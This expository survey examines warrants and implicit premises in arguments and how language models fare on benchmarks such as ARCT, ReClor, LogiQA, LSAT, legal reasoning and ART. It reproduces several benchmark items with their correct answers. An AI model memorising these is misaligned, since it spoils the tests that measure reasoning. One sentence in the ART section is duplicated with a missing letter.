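In one ARCT item, the reason is that people learn a lot from comment sections, the claim is that comment sections have not failed, and the correct warrant is "learning never hurts". The claim doesn't logically follow, though most readers can see how the argument is meant to work. People could learn a lot from comment sections, and learning could be harmless, but the sections could still have failed because abuse drove most readers away. The claim would follow if we added the premise that nothing people learn a lot from has ever failed, but that premise is false, since plenty of informative magazines have gone out of business. The weaker premise "things people learn from are usually a success"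 is more believable, but the claim doesn't follow from it.

People leave gaps even when asked to explain an answer in full. Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, sampled about 100 explanations from each of three collections, two about science questions and one about NLI items. Researchers translated them into logic by hand. On average, only 42% were valid, and about half of those contained premises that the proof didn't need. Another 26% would have been valid with one more reasonable premise. The rest contained a logical error or no discernible argument.

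One of the science questions asks which trait of bean plants is *not* affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type. The explanation is that seed type is inherited, that inherited traits are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired traits. To make this argument valid, Valentino and colleagues had to read the last statement as meaning that the environment affects *only* acquired traits. They also had to add that anything affected by a change in the environment is affected by the environment, which few people would think to write down.

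Language models can now fill many gaps of this sort if a prover shows them where the proof fails. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) used 100 items from each of the same three collections. A model translated each explanation into a richer logic than Feng and Hunter's, and the theorem prover Isabelle tried to prove the answer. When Isabelle failed, the model received the failed step and rewrote the explanation, for up to ten rounds. With DeepSeek-V3, the share of proved explanations rose from 41% to 95% on the NLI items, and from 17% to 90% and from 7% to 73% on the two sets of science questions.

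In one of the NLI items, a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation given is that they are at the park. The prover could not derive the conclusion because it had no premise that men and women are people, or that a park is outdoors.

Quan and colleagues also guarded against some proofs that rely on faulty premises. They had the prover try to derive "False" from the premises, because contradictory premises entail everything. They also had the model look for overgeneralisations such as "all animals are mammals". Feng and Hunter's program could use both checks. Still, the rising percentages count valid proofs, and a valid proof can have a false premise. False premises are less of a risk with facts like "a violin is an instrument", which have no exceptions, than with arguments about comment sections or monopolies.

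### The Tortoise and the exceptions

Adding the premise "if the reason is true, the claim is true" makes any argument valid. A system that always added this premise would pass every test of validity without having discovered anything about the argument. Someone who doubted the step from the reason to the claim would also doubt the new premise.

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), took this kind of doubt to its limit. The Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof in Euclid:

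- A: If two things each equal a third, they equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle each equal a third thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept Z, that the two sides are equal, from premises A and B. The Tortoise asks why it should, and Achilles gets it to accept C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, and asks Achilles to write down D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles is still adding steps like these to his notebook, which has more than a thousand.

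The usual moral is that premises alone are not enough to reach a conclusion, and at some point you have to use a rule instead of adding it as another premise. A SAT solver that treated A, B and Z as single letters would need C, but it would then derive Z without needing D, because the rule for using a conditional is built into the solver. This fits Hitchcock's view of a warrant as a rule people reason by. In the tiger example, the rule that takes the program from walking to moving is likewise in the embedding model and the threshold of 0.6, not among the premises.

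Carroll's example is valid from the start, so the Tortoise is being unreasonable, but someone who questions the umbrella argument may have a point. Rain is a good reason to take an umbrella, but not in a gale. Reasons like this support their claims by default, meaning that the support holds unless the circumstances are unusual. Classical entailment doesn't allow such exceptions. If rain and the warrant entail that you should take an umbrella, they still entail it when a gale is added as a premise.

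Writing every exception into the warrant would be hard, because the gale is only one of them and the list has no obvious end. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* treats the common patterns of everyday argument as holding only by default, but has annotators rebuild them as strict conditionals. Entailment then serves only as a "mechanical completeness check", while the pattern of the argument limits what an annotator may add. This seems sensible, as long as passing the check isn't taken to mean that the argument is good.

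Default support also suggests a test of whether a system grasps a warrant. The system is given the umbrella argument, then told about the gale, to see whether it withdraws the advice. Under classical entailment, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion, so Feng and Hunter's solver could not pass this test by reasoning alone.

### Arguments that attack other arguments

Feng and Hunter's next study, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, appeared in August 2026. It used much the same program on the Microtext corpus, a collection of 112 short argumentative texts in which experts had marked which statements support or attack one another. The program had to sort 420 pairs of statements into support, attack and no relation, with 140 pairs of each kind, so guessing would get about 33% right.

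With no added premise, the program's best accuracy was 42.6%. Adding one generated premise raised it to 51.2%, and adding four raised it to 55.5%. Adding a fifth premise lowered it slightly.

DeepSeek had the correct relation when it wrote the premises, so these gains don't show that the program became better at recognising relations. For a supporting pair, DeepSeek wrote steps from one statement to the other, and for an attacking pair, it wrote steps towards a contradiction. It wrote no premises for unrelated pairs, so a program could have identified all 140 of them just by checking whether a pair had extra premises. The results are better read as a test of whether the formulas preserve a connection that DeepSeek had put into words. The formulas still led to the wrong answer in a little under half of the cases.

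The selection of unrelated pairs also favoured the program. Feng and Hunter kept only pairs that an NLI model rated neutral with at least 99% confidence, and the program uses the same model to look for contradictions.

The study also treats both rebuttals and undercuts as contradictions. A rebuttal is an argument against a claim, while an undercut attacks the warrant by giving grounds to think that a reason doesn't support its claim in this case. For example, "There is a gale" undercuts the umbrella argument without denying that it is raining. Treating undercuts as contradictions requires the program to show that two statements can't both be true when they easily can. Undercuts would have been an especially good test of warrants, because nobody can recognise one without seeing how the reason was supposed to support the claim.

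### Choosing between two warrants

The other August study uses ARCT's original task. Feng and Bikakis ran the March program on all 444 test items, once with each warrant, and counted an answer only if exactly one of the two led to a proof. The program chose the correct warrant on 33 items and the wrong one on 26. The two warrants tied on the other 385.

If the program can derive a claim from the reason alone, it will usually derive it with either warrant, right or wrong. In the March results, the program could probably have derived most of the claims it proved with a human-written warrant from the reason alone, since it proved nearly as many with no warrant.

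Feng and Bikakis replaced the yes-or-no proof with a score, which suits default support better. Their translator can also produce "or" and "if", though only where the sentence contains them. The program lists the phrases in the reason and warrant that might imply or contradict each part of the claim. It then computes a quantity called logical resistance:

resistance = (extra conflict from assuming the claim / maximum conflict) − share of the claim already supported

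Lower scores are better. A simple version uses only the link with the highest confidence for each part of the claim. The full version averages the resistance over all possible links, including the option of no link.

In the item about learning from comment sections, for example, the wrong warrant is "too much learning hurts". The only uncertain part of the claim is whether the section failed, and each warrant gives five options.

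| Link to "section fail" | "Too much learning hurts" | "Learning never hurts" |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0 | 0 |
| "Comment section" contradicts it | −1 | −1 |
| "Person learn lot" contradicts it | −1 | −1 |
| "Person learn toward section" contradicts it | −1 | −1 |
| A phrase about hurting implies it | 0.296 | 0 |
| Average | −0.541 | −0.600 |

The most confident link is the same for both warrants, so the simple version ties. The full version correctly picks "learning never hurts", by a small margin. The three contradictions all come from the reason, and the warrants' scores differ only in the last link. The NLI model associates hurting with failing, and the correct warrant denies that learning hurts. That association is at least related to the argument, but it is close to matching one unpleasant word with another. The model was also 85% confident that the phrase "comment section" contradicts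 "section fail", which makes no sense. Cutting sentences into fragments seems to remove much of the information an NLI model needs.

The next table gives the results for ARCT and 400 of the short stories. The "half credit" columns count each tie as half a correct answer, the expected score from breaking the tie with a coin toss.

| Method | ARCT, correct | ARCT, half credit | Stories, correct | Stories, half credit |
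|---|---|---|---|---|
| March program | 7.4% | 50.8% | 11.0% | 38.9% |
| Most confident links | 20.1% | 52.5% | 36.5% | 50.1% |
| Average over links | 50.9% | 54.3% | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| NLI model on whole sentences | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

With averaging, the full version answers more than twice as many ARCT items correctly as the simple version, but mostly because it breaks ties. On the 288 items where the simple version tied, the full version scored 51.8% with half credit for ties, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Its overall lead under the same scoring is also small enough to be due to chance. On the stories, neither version does better than guessing.

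The NLI model does much better when it is given whole sentences and no formulas. Feng and Bikakis acknowledge this but defend their method because it records how it reached each answer. They also list its limits: it compares only two candidates, gives each sentence a single translation, treats the choices of links as independent, and inherits the mistakes of the parser and the NLI model.

The record is useful for finding those mistakes. In one story, Bill was poor, and at the end he made less money as a computer scientist than he did before. The right explanation is that his business went bankrupt and he had to take a new job, but the full version chose "His business is worth millions". The translator had split the ending into fragments, two of which read "Bill make money", and a business worth millions fits those well.

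## Assumption questions from law school and civil service exams

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use, presents a short argument and asks for either an assumption the argument needs or one that would be enough to prove its conclusion. By asking these as separate kinds of question, exam writers avoid having to choose between a believable premise and a valid argument.

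Write R for the stated reasons, C for the conclusion and A for the assumption.

- A is a necessary assumption if R no longer supports C once A is false.
- A is a sufficient assumption if R and A together entail C.

The umbrella argument needs the assumption that an umbrella keeps off at least some rain. If that is false, the rain is no reason to take one. But this assumption isn't sufficient to establish the conclusion. Assuming that everyone should take an umbrella whenever it rains would be sufficient, but the argument doesn't need it, because taking an umbrella could be good advice for you even if cyclists are better off with a raincoat.

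### One question of each kind

The *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions* from the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which sets the test, include both kinds. In the first, lava dammed a river in western Asia two million years ago and formed a lake that lasted half a million years. Scientists have found bones of a human ancestor in the lake's sediments, above the lava. The conclusion is that human ancestors lived in the region between two million and one and a half million years ago.

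The required assumption is that the bones were already in the sediments when the lake dried up. If they weren't, they got there later and could belong to someone who lived much more recently, so the argument fails. The most popular wrong answer was that the lava held no human fossils. If it did hold some, human ancestors were also around before the lake formed, which doesn't weaken the argument.

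The correct answer still doesn't prove the conclusion. A stream could have washed much older bones into the lake.

In the second question, critics say that any contemporary poet who writes in rhyme and metre is performing a politically conservative act. The argument against them is that two such poets are progressive feminists. The correct answer is the assumption that politically progressive people cannot perform politically conservative acts, which makes the two poets counterexamples to the critics' claim.

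Few people would believe that premise, and the argument could do without it. It would be enough if these two poets were not performing a conservative act when they wrote their poems. So someone who applied the denial test here would reject the right answer.

The table compares these two assumptions with the correct warrant of ARCT's Google item.

| Assumption | Does it prove the conclusion? | Does denying it wreck the argument? |
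|---|---|---|
| The bones were there before the lake dried up | No | Yes |
| Progressives can't perform conservative acts | Yes | No |
| Other search engines do not redirect to Google | No | Not necessarily |

The ARCT warrant is neither kind in the strict sense. The argument would survive if one or two other search engines redirected to Google, because people could use the rest. ARCT's *alternative* warrant, that all of them redirect, would defeat it. An ARCT item is therefore a bit like a denial test with the denial already written out. On the LSAT, test-takers have to think of the denial themselves for each of five mostly unrelated options.

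### ReClor and LogiQA

Two collections published in 2020 turned such exams into tests for language models. For *ReClor*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) gathered 6,138 questions from websites and books, 91% of them from real papers of the LSAT or the GMAT, an exam for business school applicants. They deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four, and sorted the 1,000 questions in the test set into 17 types. Necessary assumptions made up 11.4% and sufficient assumptions 3.0%, so only about 144 of these questions are directly about assumptions. Some other types are closely related, such as questions about what would weaken an argument or which flaw it contains.

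Ten graduate students each answered ten of the test questions and averaged 63%. Yu and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% rather than measuring it, reasoning that the exams contain no ambiguous questions.

In *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) used 8,678 questions from China's civil service exam, translated into English by professional translators. Three postgraduates averaged 86% on a sample of 500, and for 95% of the questions in that sample, at least one of the three was right. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 35%, compared with 25% for guessing.

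In one LogiQA question, the premise is that none of the employees living in dormitory area A are textile workers, and the conclusion is that some employees in workshop B do not live in area A. The missing premise is that some textile workers work in workshop B. This is a sufficient assumption, and like the argument about Hermes, the question tests deduction and almost no common sense. Liu and colleagues classify their questions by the form of deduction, such as reasoning with "if" or "or", so they don't report how many ask for a missing premise.

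*DivLogicEval* (2025) objects that the two collections mix logic with common sense, which makes it hard to tell which skill has improved when a score goes up. The objection is fair if the goal is to measure pure logic. Finding warrants takes both skills, so the lake question tests it better than the dormitory question does, and a total score that combines both kinds of question is hard to interpret.

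### Sorting questions by their options

Yu and colleagues knew of Niven and Kao's work on BERT and expected their exam questions to contain cues too. They trained five models on the answer options without the argument or the question, and the models' average scores on the test set ranged from 41.7% to 43.2%. Right options were slightly longer than wrong ones on average, and a few words, such as "motive", occurred more often in right ones, but these differences were too small to explain the scores.

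They then used these models to divide the test. They trained each model four times from different random starting points and counted a question as easy if at least one model got it right in all four runs. A random guesser would get one question in 256 right all four times, or about four in the whole test, so five guessers would produce about 20 easy questions in total. The real models produced 440. The remaining 560 became the hard set.

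| Solver | What it saw | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Everything | 73.0% | 23.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Options only | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | Everything | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained first on school exams | Everything | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students | Everything | 57.1% | 67.2% |

GPT, the 2018 forerunner of GPT-2, did no better than guessing on the hard questions, so its score of 45% on the whole test came from the easy ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models of the time were good at exploiting biases and poor at reasoning, which is too harsh on RoBERTa. The hard set consists of questions on which cues in the options had failed, so low scores there are partly a result of how the questions were selected, and RoBERTa scored below 25% on them without the arguments. Seeing the arguments raised its score by 17.5 points. Training on English exams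 for Chinese schoolchildren added another 14 and brought its score on the whole test to 65.1%, just above the graduate students.

The students did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones. Their percentages correspond to 39 correct answers out of 58 hard questions and 24 out of 42 easy ones. Chance could easily produce this difference, but there is no sign that the easy questions were easier for people.

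### From GPT-4 to a perfect LSAT

GPT-4 overtook the graduate students in 2023. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) typed 100 ReClor questions into its chat window by hand, and it got 92 right. ChatGPT scored 57% on the full set of 500 that included these questions. On LogiQA 2.0, an enlarged version of the Chinese collection, GPT-4 got 73 out of 97 right. On newer civil service questions, from 2022 onwards, it got only 54 out of 112.

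The same group repeated the tests on the full sets later that year in *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 scored 87.2% on ReClor, 72.3% on LogiQA 2.0 and 58.5% on the newer questions, where people averaged 83%.

Much of the drop on newer questions is probably due to a change in the exams, which now contain fewer questions about categories and more about conditions and alternatives. Models had done worse on those last two types since 2020. GPT-4 may also have memorised some answers to the older questions in training, but memorisation can't explain why RoBERTa fell from 48.8% to 33.2%, slightly more than GPT-4 did, because RoBERTa came out in 2019, before LogiQA existed.

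The best recent evidence is *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which tested eight models on the April 2025 LSAT. The exam was newer than the training data of all eight, and it has 50 logical reasoning questions and 27 on reading comprehension. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 correctly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 missed one each, which still earns the maximum score of 180 on this exam. GPT-4 had scored 163 on the LSAT in 2023.

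The next table covers logical reasoning only. The older questions come from ten earlier exams that may have been in the models' training data. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Ku could switch this off for two of them.

| Model | April 2025 (50 questions) | Older exams (633 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 97.8% |
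| GPT-5 | 98% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 92% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning off | 88% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 54% | 54.0% |

Contamination can't explain these scores, because the leading models did about as well on the new exam as on the old ones. Shuffling the options made no meaningful difference either. Cues in the options are harder to rule out, since Ku didn't run the models without the arguments, and *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* found that recent models can still beat chance on other tests from the options alone. But a score can beat chance and still be far below 98%, and cues alone could produce a score that high only if they revealed nearly every answer.

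Ku doesn't report results for assumption questions separately. This hardly matters for the April 2025 exam, since a model that got everything right also got the assumption questions right. If assumption questions were as common in the older exams as in ReClor, they made up roughly 91 of the 633 questions. GPT-5 made about six mistakes on those exams, so even if every mistake was on an assumption question, it got about 93% of the assumption questions right.

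Earlier models may have been less accurate on sufficient assumptions than on most other question types. *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023) followed up ReClor questions by asking models why an option was right or wrong. Accuracy was lower for sufficient assumptions than for questions about weakening an argument, but the differences between types were not significant. The follow-up questions were also flawed, because models could often answer them correctly without reading the argument. Removing it lowered accuracy by only about four points, and not at all when the prompt included five worked examples.

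Ku prints what all eight models wrote about one question, which shows more clearly how they treat assumptions. Some scholars hold that Massachusetts, in 1690, was the first government outside China to issue paper currency. A researcher disagrees because in 1685 the government of New France, short of coins, paid its soldiers in playing cards that they could spend. Test takers must identify the assumption that would make the researcher's conclusion follow, which is that playing cards in Quebec at that time were made of paper.

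All six larger models answered this question correctly. However, DeepSeek-R1 called it "a necessary assumption question", and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed its choice with the denial test, which checks whether an assumption is necessary, though the question asks for a sufficient one. The mistake didn't change their answers because the assumption about the paper cards is very nearly necessary as well as sufficient. On the question about the poets, the same mistake would lead a careful solver away from the right answer. It would be worth checking whether models that score 98% overall make errors on questions like that one, whose sufficient assumption isn't necessary.

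The 7B model in the table, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, chose the option that people in Massachusetts had no playing cards before 1690. This option mentions both the cards and the colony, but denying it does not weaken the argument. The model still called it a necessary assumption, having learned to write like a good solver but not to apply the test.

### Taking away the right answer

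A solver that understands why each wrong option is wrong should reject them all when the right one is missing. Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models* by altering ReClor and LogiQA. They shuffled the options, replaced the right option with "none of the other options is correct", or did both. When they replaced the right option, they also added a sentence to the question telling the model that it could say there was no correct answer.

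| Options | GPT-3.5, ReClor | GPT-4, ReClor | GPT-4, LogiQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.0% | 87.4% | 52.3% |
| Shuffled | 57.3% | 84.1% | 26.2% |
| Right answer replaced | 19.2% | 14.5% | 17.3% |
| Both changes | 18.5% | 13.1% | 16.9% |

GPT-4's score fell from 87% to below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have strongly favored wrong options. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on the doubly altered ReClor questions only from 13% to 18%.

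The test is somewhat unfair. According to the LSAT's directions, more than one option could conceivably answer some questions, and test takers should pick the best. If the best option is removed, the second best may be a defensible answer to a question about what most strengthens an argument. Questions about necessary assumptions are better suited to the test because the denial test sets a fixed standard. If you remove the right answer from the lake question, none of the other four options is an assumption the argument requires. Bao and colleagues don't give separate results for necessary assumption questions.

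The LogiQA 2.0 column is also odd because shuffling cut GPT-4's score in half, even though Bao and colleagues treat this collection as one that GPT-4 had not seen in training. A model that had never seen the questions should do about equally well in any order. On the original LogiQA, shuffling raised GPT-4's score from 43% to 53%. Swings like these make it hard to trust small differences anywhere in the results.

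Bao and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on LogiQA 2.0 questions, half of which they had altered in both ways. Its score on the doubly altered test questions rose from 15% to 79%. They see this as evidence that varied training data makes a model more robust.

A simpler explanation is that Alpaca learned a new cue. The words "none of the other options is correct" appeared in the altered questions only as the right answer, in both training and testing, so a model that always chose them would score 100% without reading anything else. Alpaca's other scores fit this explanation. After this training, it got 35% of the unaltered LogiQA 2.0 questions right, and 21% when the options were only shuffled. After the same training on the original LogiQA, it got 66% of the doubly altered questions right and 4% of the unaltered ones. To prevent this, the researchers could have replaced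 a wrong option with the new phrase in half of the altered questions.

Another remedy was to have a program add logically equivalent restatements to the options and the argument. GPT-4's score on the doubly altered ReClor questions rose from 13.1% to 87.7%, slightly above its score on the originals. Restating "if not A then not B" as "if B then A" may well help a model, but the gain is suspiciously large. An option such as "none of the other options is correct" gives the program little to restate, so it may have stood out as the only one without an addition.

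Models still lost accuracy on tests of this kind in early 2025. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on school and university subjects. Scores dropped by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was the right answer, regardless of model size. The loss was 14.6% in mathematics and 48.1% in business ethics. This makes sense, because someone who has calculated an answer can see that it isn't listed, while in ethics you have to judge each option. Arguments about everyday matters are more like the ethics questions. *None of the Others* (2025) made a similar change and found that every model lost accuracy, by 10% to 92.5% depending on the model.

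Both studies came out before GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and neither used assumption questions. Ku repeated only the shuffling, the easier half of the challenge, with the newer models. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model with a near-perfect LSAT score can also recognise when an argument requires none of the assumptions offered.

A milder change, lengthening one option, also affects scores. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) reports that lengthening the right option raised the scores of all the models tested, up to GPT-4o, and that lengthening a wrong one lowered them. The right options in ReClor are already slightly longer, so favoring longer options would have helped models a little there.

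### When the warrant is a rule of law

*The Legal Argument Reasoning Task in Civil Procedure* (Bongard, Held and Habernal, 2022) presents a task that, unlike the LSAT, requires legal training. Ivan Habernal also led the work on ARCT. The questions cover material from the first-year law curriculum and come from a textbook on how American courts handle lawsuits between private parties. Each item has an introduction, a question and one possible answer, and the solver has to decide whether the answer is right.

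Suppose a woman from Ohio sues a driver from Texas under state law in federal court, seeking $50,000 for a crash. The proposed answer is that the court can hear the case because the woman and the driver are from different states. The reason is true and relevant, and common sense gives no grounds for objecting. But the warrant is incomplete, because the rule also requires more than $75,000 to be at stake. As with Toulmin's example of Harry and the British Nationality Acts, the warrant depends on what a statute says, so nobody could work it out from general knowledge of courts and car crashes.

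Each item's introduction supplies some of the law, so the task tests whether a model can both remember a rule and apply it. Bongard and colleagues found that a model trained on legal text did somewhat better than guessing, but they still considered the task an open problem.

It became Task 5 of SemEval-2024, in which 21 teams took part. According to *eagerlearners at SemEval2024 Task 5* (2024), the data had 848 entries, and the test set came from the last tenth of each chapter, where the textbook's harder questions tend to be. Schumacher and Rios (2024), in *Team UTSA-NLP at SemEval 2024 Task 5*, came fifth by combining several prompts for GPT-4. Their macro F1 was 0.81 on the validation data and 0.73 on the test set. The drop may be due to the harder questions, or Schumacher and Rios may have chosen prompts that happened to suit the validation data.

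Chlapanis, Androutsopoulos and Galanis (2024), in *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5*, tried to teach the reasoning to a much smaller model. The textbook explains why each answer is right or wrong. They had ChatGPT turn these analyses into explanations to train on, so that the legal reasoning came from a lawyer rather than from ChatGPT. Their system came 15th. The explanations covered the training questions, but a new question may depend on a rule that no explanation mentions.

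GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do better. The LSAT results don't show how much better, because the exam's questions are written to include everything a test-taker needs except ordinary common sense.

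## Argument maps and faulty arguments as tests

Most of the tests so far use one reason and one claim, but people often argue in several steps and deal with objections along the way. An argument map is a drawing of such an argument. Each statement is a node, and an arrow between two nodes means that one statement supports or attacks the other. A short text about dog owners, for example, could give a map with these arrows:

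- "The green spaces are there for our recreation" supports "the city should be kept tidy".
- "The city should be kept tidy" supports "dog owners should pay higher fines for dog dirt".
- "There aren't enough bins for dog dirt" attacks "dog owners should pay higher fines for dog dirt".

Argument maps usually leave out warrants, the unstated assumptions behind the arrows. The first arrow depends on the assumption that dog dirt spoils a park for the people who use it. A model that can tell which statements belong together may be using this assumption, or it may be relying on the word "for" before the remark about recreation.

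### The Argument Reasoning Tasks

*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) turned seven collections of mapped arguments into 112,212 multiple-choice questions, the Argument Reasoning Tasks (ART). The collections include student essays, medical abstracts, computer graphics papers and transcripts of *Question Time*, a British political talk show. The researchers searched the maps for certain patterns and asked for one or two of the statements in each. They drew four wrong options at random from elsewhere in the same argument, leaving out any that would also have been correct.

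The sixteen tasks cover four patterns. In a serial argument, one statement supports a second, which may support a third. Linked premises support a conclusion only together, while each convergent premise supports it separately. In a divergent argument, one premise supports two conclusions.

The researchers tested versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, along with GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the macro F1 scores, out of 100, of the two strongest models on the *Question Time* questions.

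| Pattern | What the model has to find | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | Conclusion of one step | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| Serial | Premise of one step | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| Serial | Last statement of a two-step chain | 48.8 | 51.4 |
| Serial | First statement of a two-step chain | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| Serial | Middle of a two-step chain | 71.7 | 75.7 |
| Serial | Both middle statements of a three-step chain | 8.8 | 6.4 |
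| Linked | One premise | 65.2 | 58.2 |
| Linked | Both premises | 31.6 | 27.8 |
| Linked | Conclusion | 62.3 | 53.7 |
| Convergent | One premise | 55.0 | 52.1 |
| Convergent | Both premises | 28.4 | 19.3 |
| Convergent | Conclusion | 73.1 | 62.5 |
| Convergent | A second two-step route to the conclusion | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| Divergent | One conclusion | 51.3 | 50.4 |
| Divergent | Both conclusions | 24.6 | 17.7 |
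| Divergent | Shared premise | 48.5 | 46.7 |

Gemechu and colleagues take 20% as the score for guessing and conclude that models often do worse than chance on the harder tasks. But guessing two statements, each from a list of five, gets both right only 4% of the time. GPT-4o scored 55 when it had to find one convergent premise and 28.4 when it had to find two. If it chose each of the two premises with the accuracy it showed on one, it would find both about 30% of the time. So if an answer counted only when both premises were right, the two-premise task may be hard mainly because a model has to make two correct choices.

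The three-step chain is an exception. In one item, the model has to work out how Indonesia's awareness that the world rejects unsustainable palm oil leads to the conclusion that the country could profit from its natural capital. The options include government policies against deforestation, a price on carbon and a fall in deforestation. Careful readers could disagree about which two belong in the chain, and in what order.

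t is easy to imagine careful readers disagreeing about which two belong in the chain, and in what order.

Some of the lowest scores are probably arithmetic mistakes. One collection has only 11 questions for each divergent task, so one correct answer would score about 9%, yet Qwen 2.5-72B scored 1.4% on finding one conclusion. The divergent scores of Qwen, Llama and Mistral are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if someone had divided the number of correct answers by 500 instead of by the number of questions. If so, Qwen got seven of the 11 right, and its *Question Time* score on the same task rises from 36% to 46%, not far below GPT-4o's.

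### Which questions need a warrant?

Linked premises are the closest thing in ART to ARCT's warrants, but only about 2% of ART's questions come from the linked tasks, and their premises are stated explicitly.

In one of these questions, the reason is "you wanted to do that all through income tax" and the conclusion is that people would pay even more income tax. The right option is evidently "it's a penny on income tax plus three pence on fuel duty". A model could find it by matching words, because it is the only option that mentions income tax. The options don't include the warrant, which is that raising the same sum from one tax instead of two means raising that tax further.

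The topic helps less in a question about airports. The premise is that the electronic boards are "usually updated minute by minute", and the conclusion is that notification isn't much of a problem at most airports. The wrong options are also about delays and notifications, so it helps to realise that passengers can read the boards. However, the question includes the whole text, where the conclusion comes just before the premise.

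The dog question makes the answer even more obvious. The model must choose the statement that supports keeping the city tidy. The text says that the city should be tidy, "for they are there for our recreation", and the correct option repeats these words, including the first "for". Gemechu and colleagues compare their tasks to completing enthymemes, and see an advantage in having the original text supply the answer. But in the questions they print, the missing statement is still in the text, so the model only has to find it. Removing the connecting words and shuffling the sentences would show how much the scores depend on such clues.

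Random wrong options can also make a question easy. GPT-4o averaged 90.5 on the serial tasks from computer graphics papers, compared with 53.6 on those from *Question Time*. Gemechu and colleagues point out that the papers average 324 statements per argument, against 15 for *Question Time*, so the wrong options are often about an unrelated subject. This explanation is plausible, but the easier options barely helped DeepSeek-R1, which scored 56.8 on the papers and 55.8 on *Question Time*.

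When GPT-4o had to write the missing statements itself, its F1 fell to 25.8 on 95 examples, mostly because it copied or combined statements from the text. The two experts who marked the answers agreed with a kappa of only 0.44. Gemechu and colleagues suggest the original annotators' kappa of 0.6 as an upper bound for the multiple-choice questions, but this isn't a human score for ART, because kappa and F1 are different scales and the annotators were mapping whole arguments.

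The collections contain more than 3,000 attacks, but all sixteen tasks are about support, so none of them tests whether a model can recognise an undercut.

### Changing the form of the answer

An earlier study, *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2024), tested whether GPT-3 and GPT-4 could find arguments at all, using reviews of scientific papers and the replies to them. In one task, the models had to mark which sentences belonged to an argument and where each argument began. In the other, they had to match each of the reviewer's points with the reply to it. The researchers kept the task description fixed but changed the form of the text and of the answer.

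| System and form of answer | Finding arguments (F1) | Matching points with replies (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, copying out sentences | 39.9 | 18.6 |
| GPT-3, giving line numbers | 62.0 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4, copying out sentences | 64.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4, giving line numbers | 70.6 | 49.9 |
| Best earlier system | 72.4 | 39.9 |
| Random guessing | about 33 | 14 |

Asking the models for line numbers worked less well when the lines in the text weren't numbered. When the models had to present the matches as a grid of zeros and ones, F1 fell to 9.9, which is worse than guessing. Scores peaked with four worked examples and declined with more, except when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

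De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models could not reason reliably about arguments, despite giving "an excellent appearance of being able to do so". Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because a person who understood every argument might still make mistakes when filling in a large grid, and extra examples make a prompt longer as well as more informative. Also, neither task requires the solver to explain why a reason supports a claim.

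The kind of answer a test asks for still affects newer models' results. Gemechu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored nearly the same with two independently written prompts, but both prompts asked for the same kind of answer. When a 2026 experiment on faulty arguments changed the kind of answer requested, Claude Sonnet 5's results reversed.

### Arguments with a bad link

A fallacy is a faulty argument that often resembles a good one. The philosopher Douglas Walton described common patterns of argument, called schemes, and listed critical questions for each. One question for an appeal to an expert is whether the person is really an expert on the subject. An argument about the climate that cites a talk-show host fails this test, though it has the same form as one that cites a climatologist. Both rely on the warrant that experts are usually right about their subject, which applies only to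 the climatologist.

ARCT doesn't test this judgement, as the item about milk and marijuana shows.

Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes a competition built around such judgements. Its organisers took fallacies from Reddit comments and chose other arguments because they resembled a fallacy without committing one. In their example of a fallacy, someone condemns all Hondas because a friend's car failed at 80,000 miles and their own had transmission trouble. The bad warrant is that two cars are enough to judge a whole brand.

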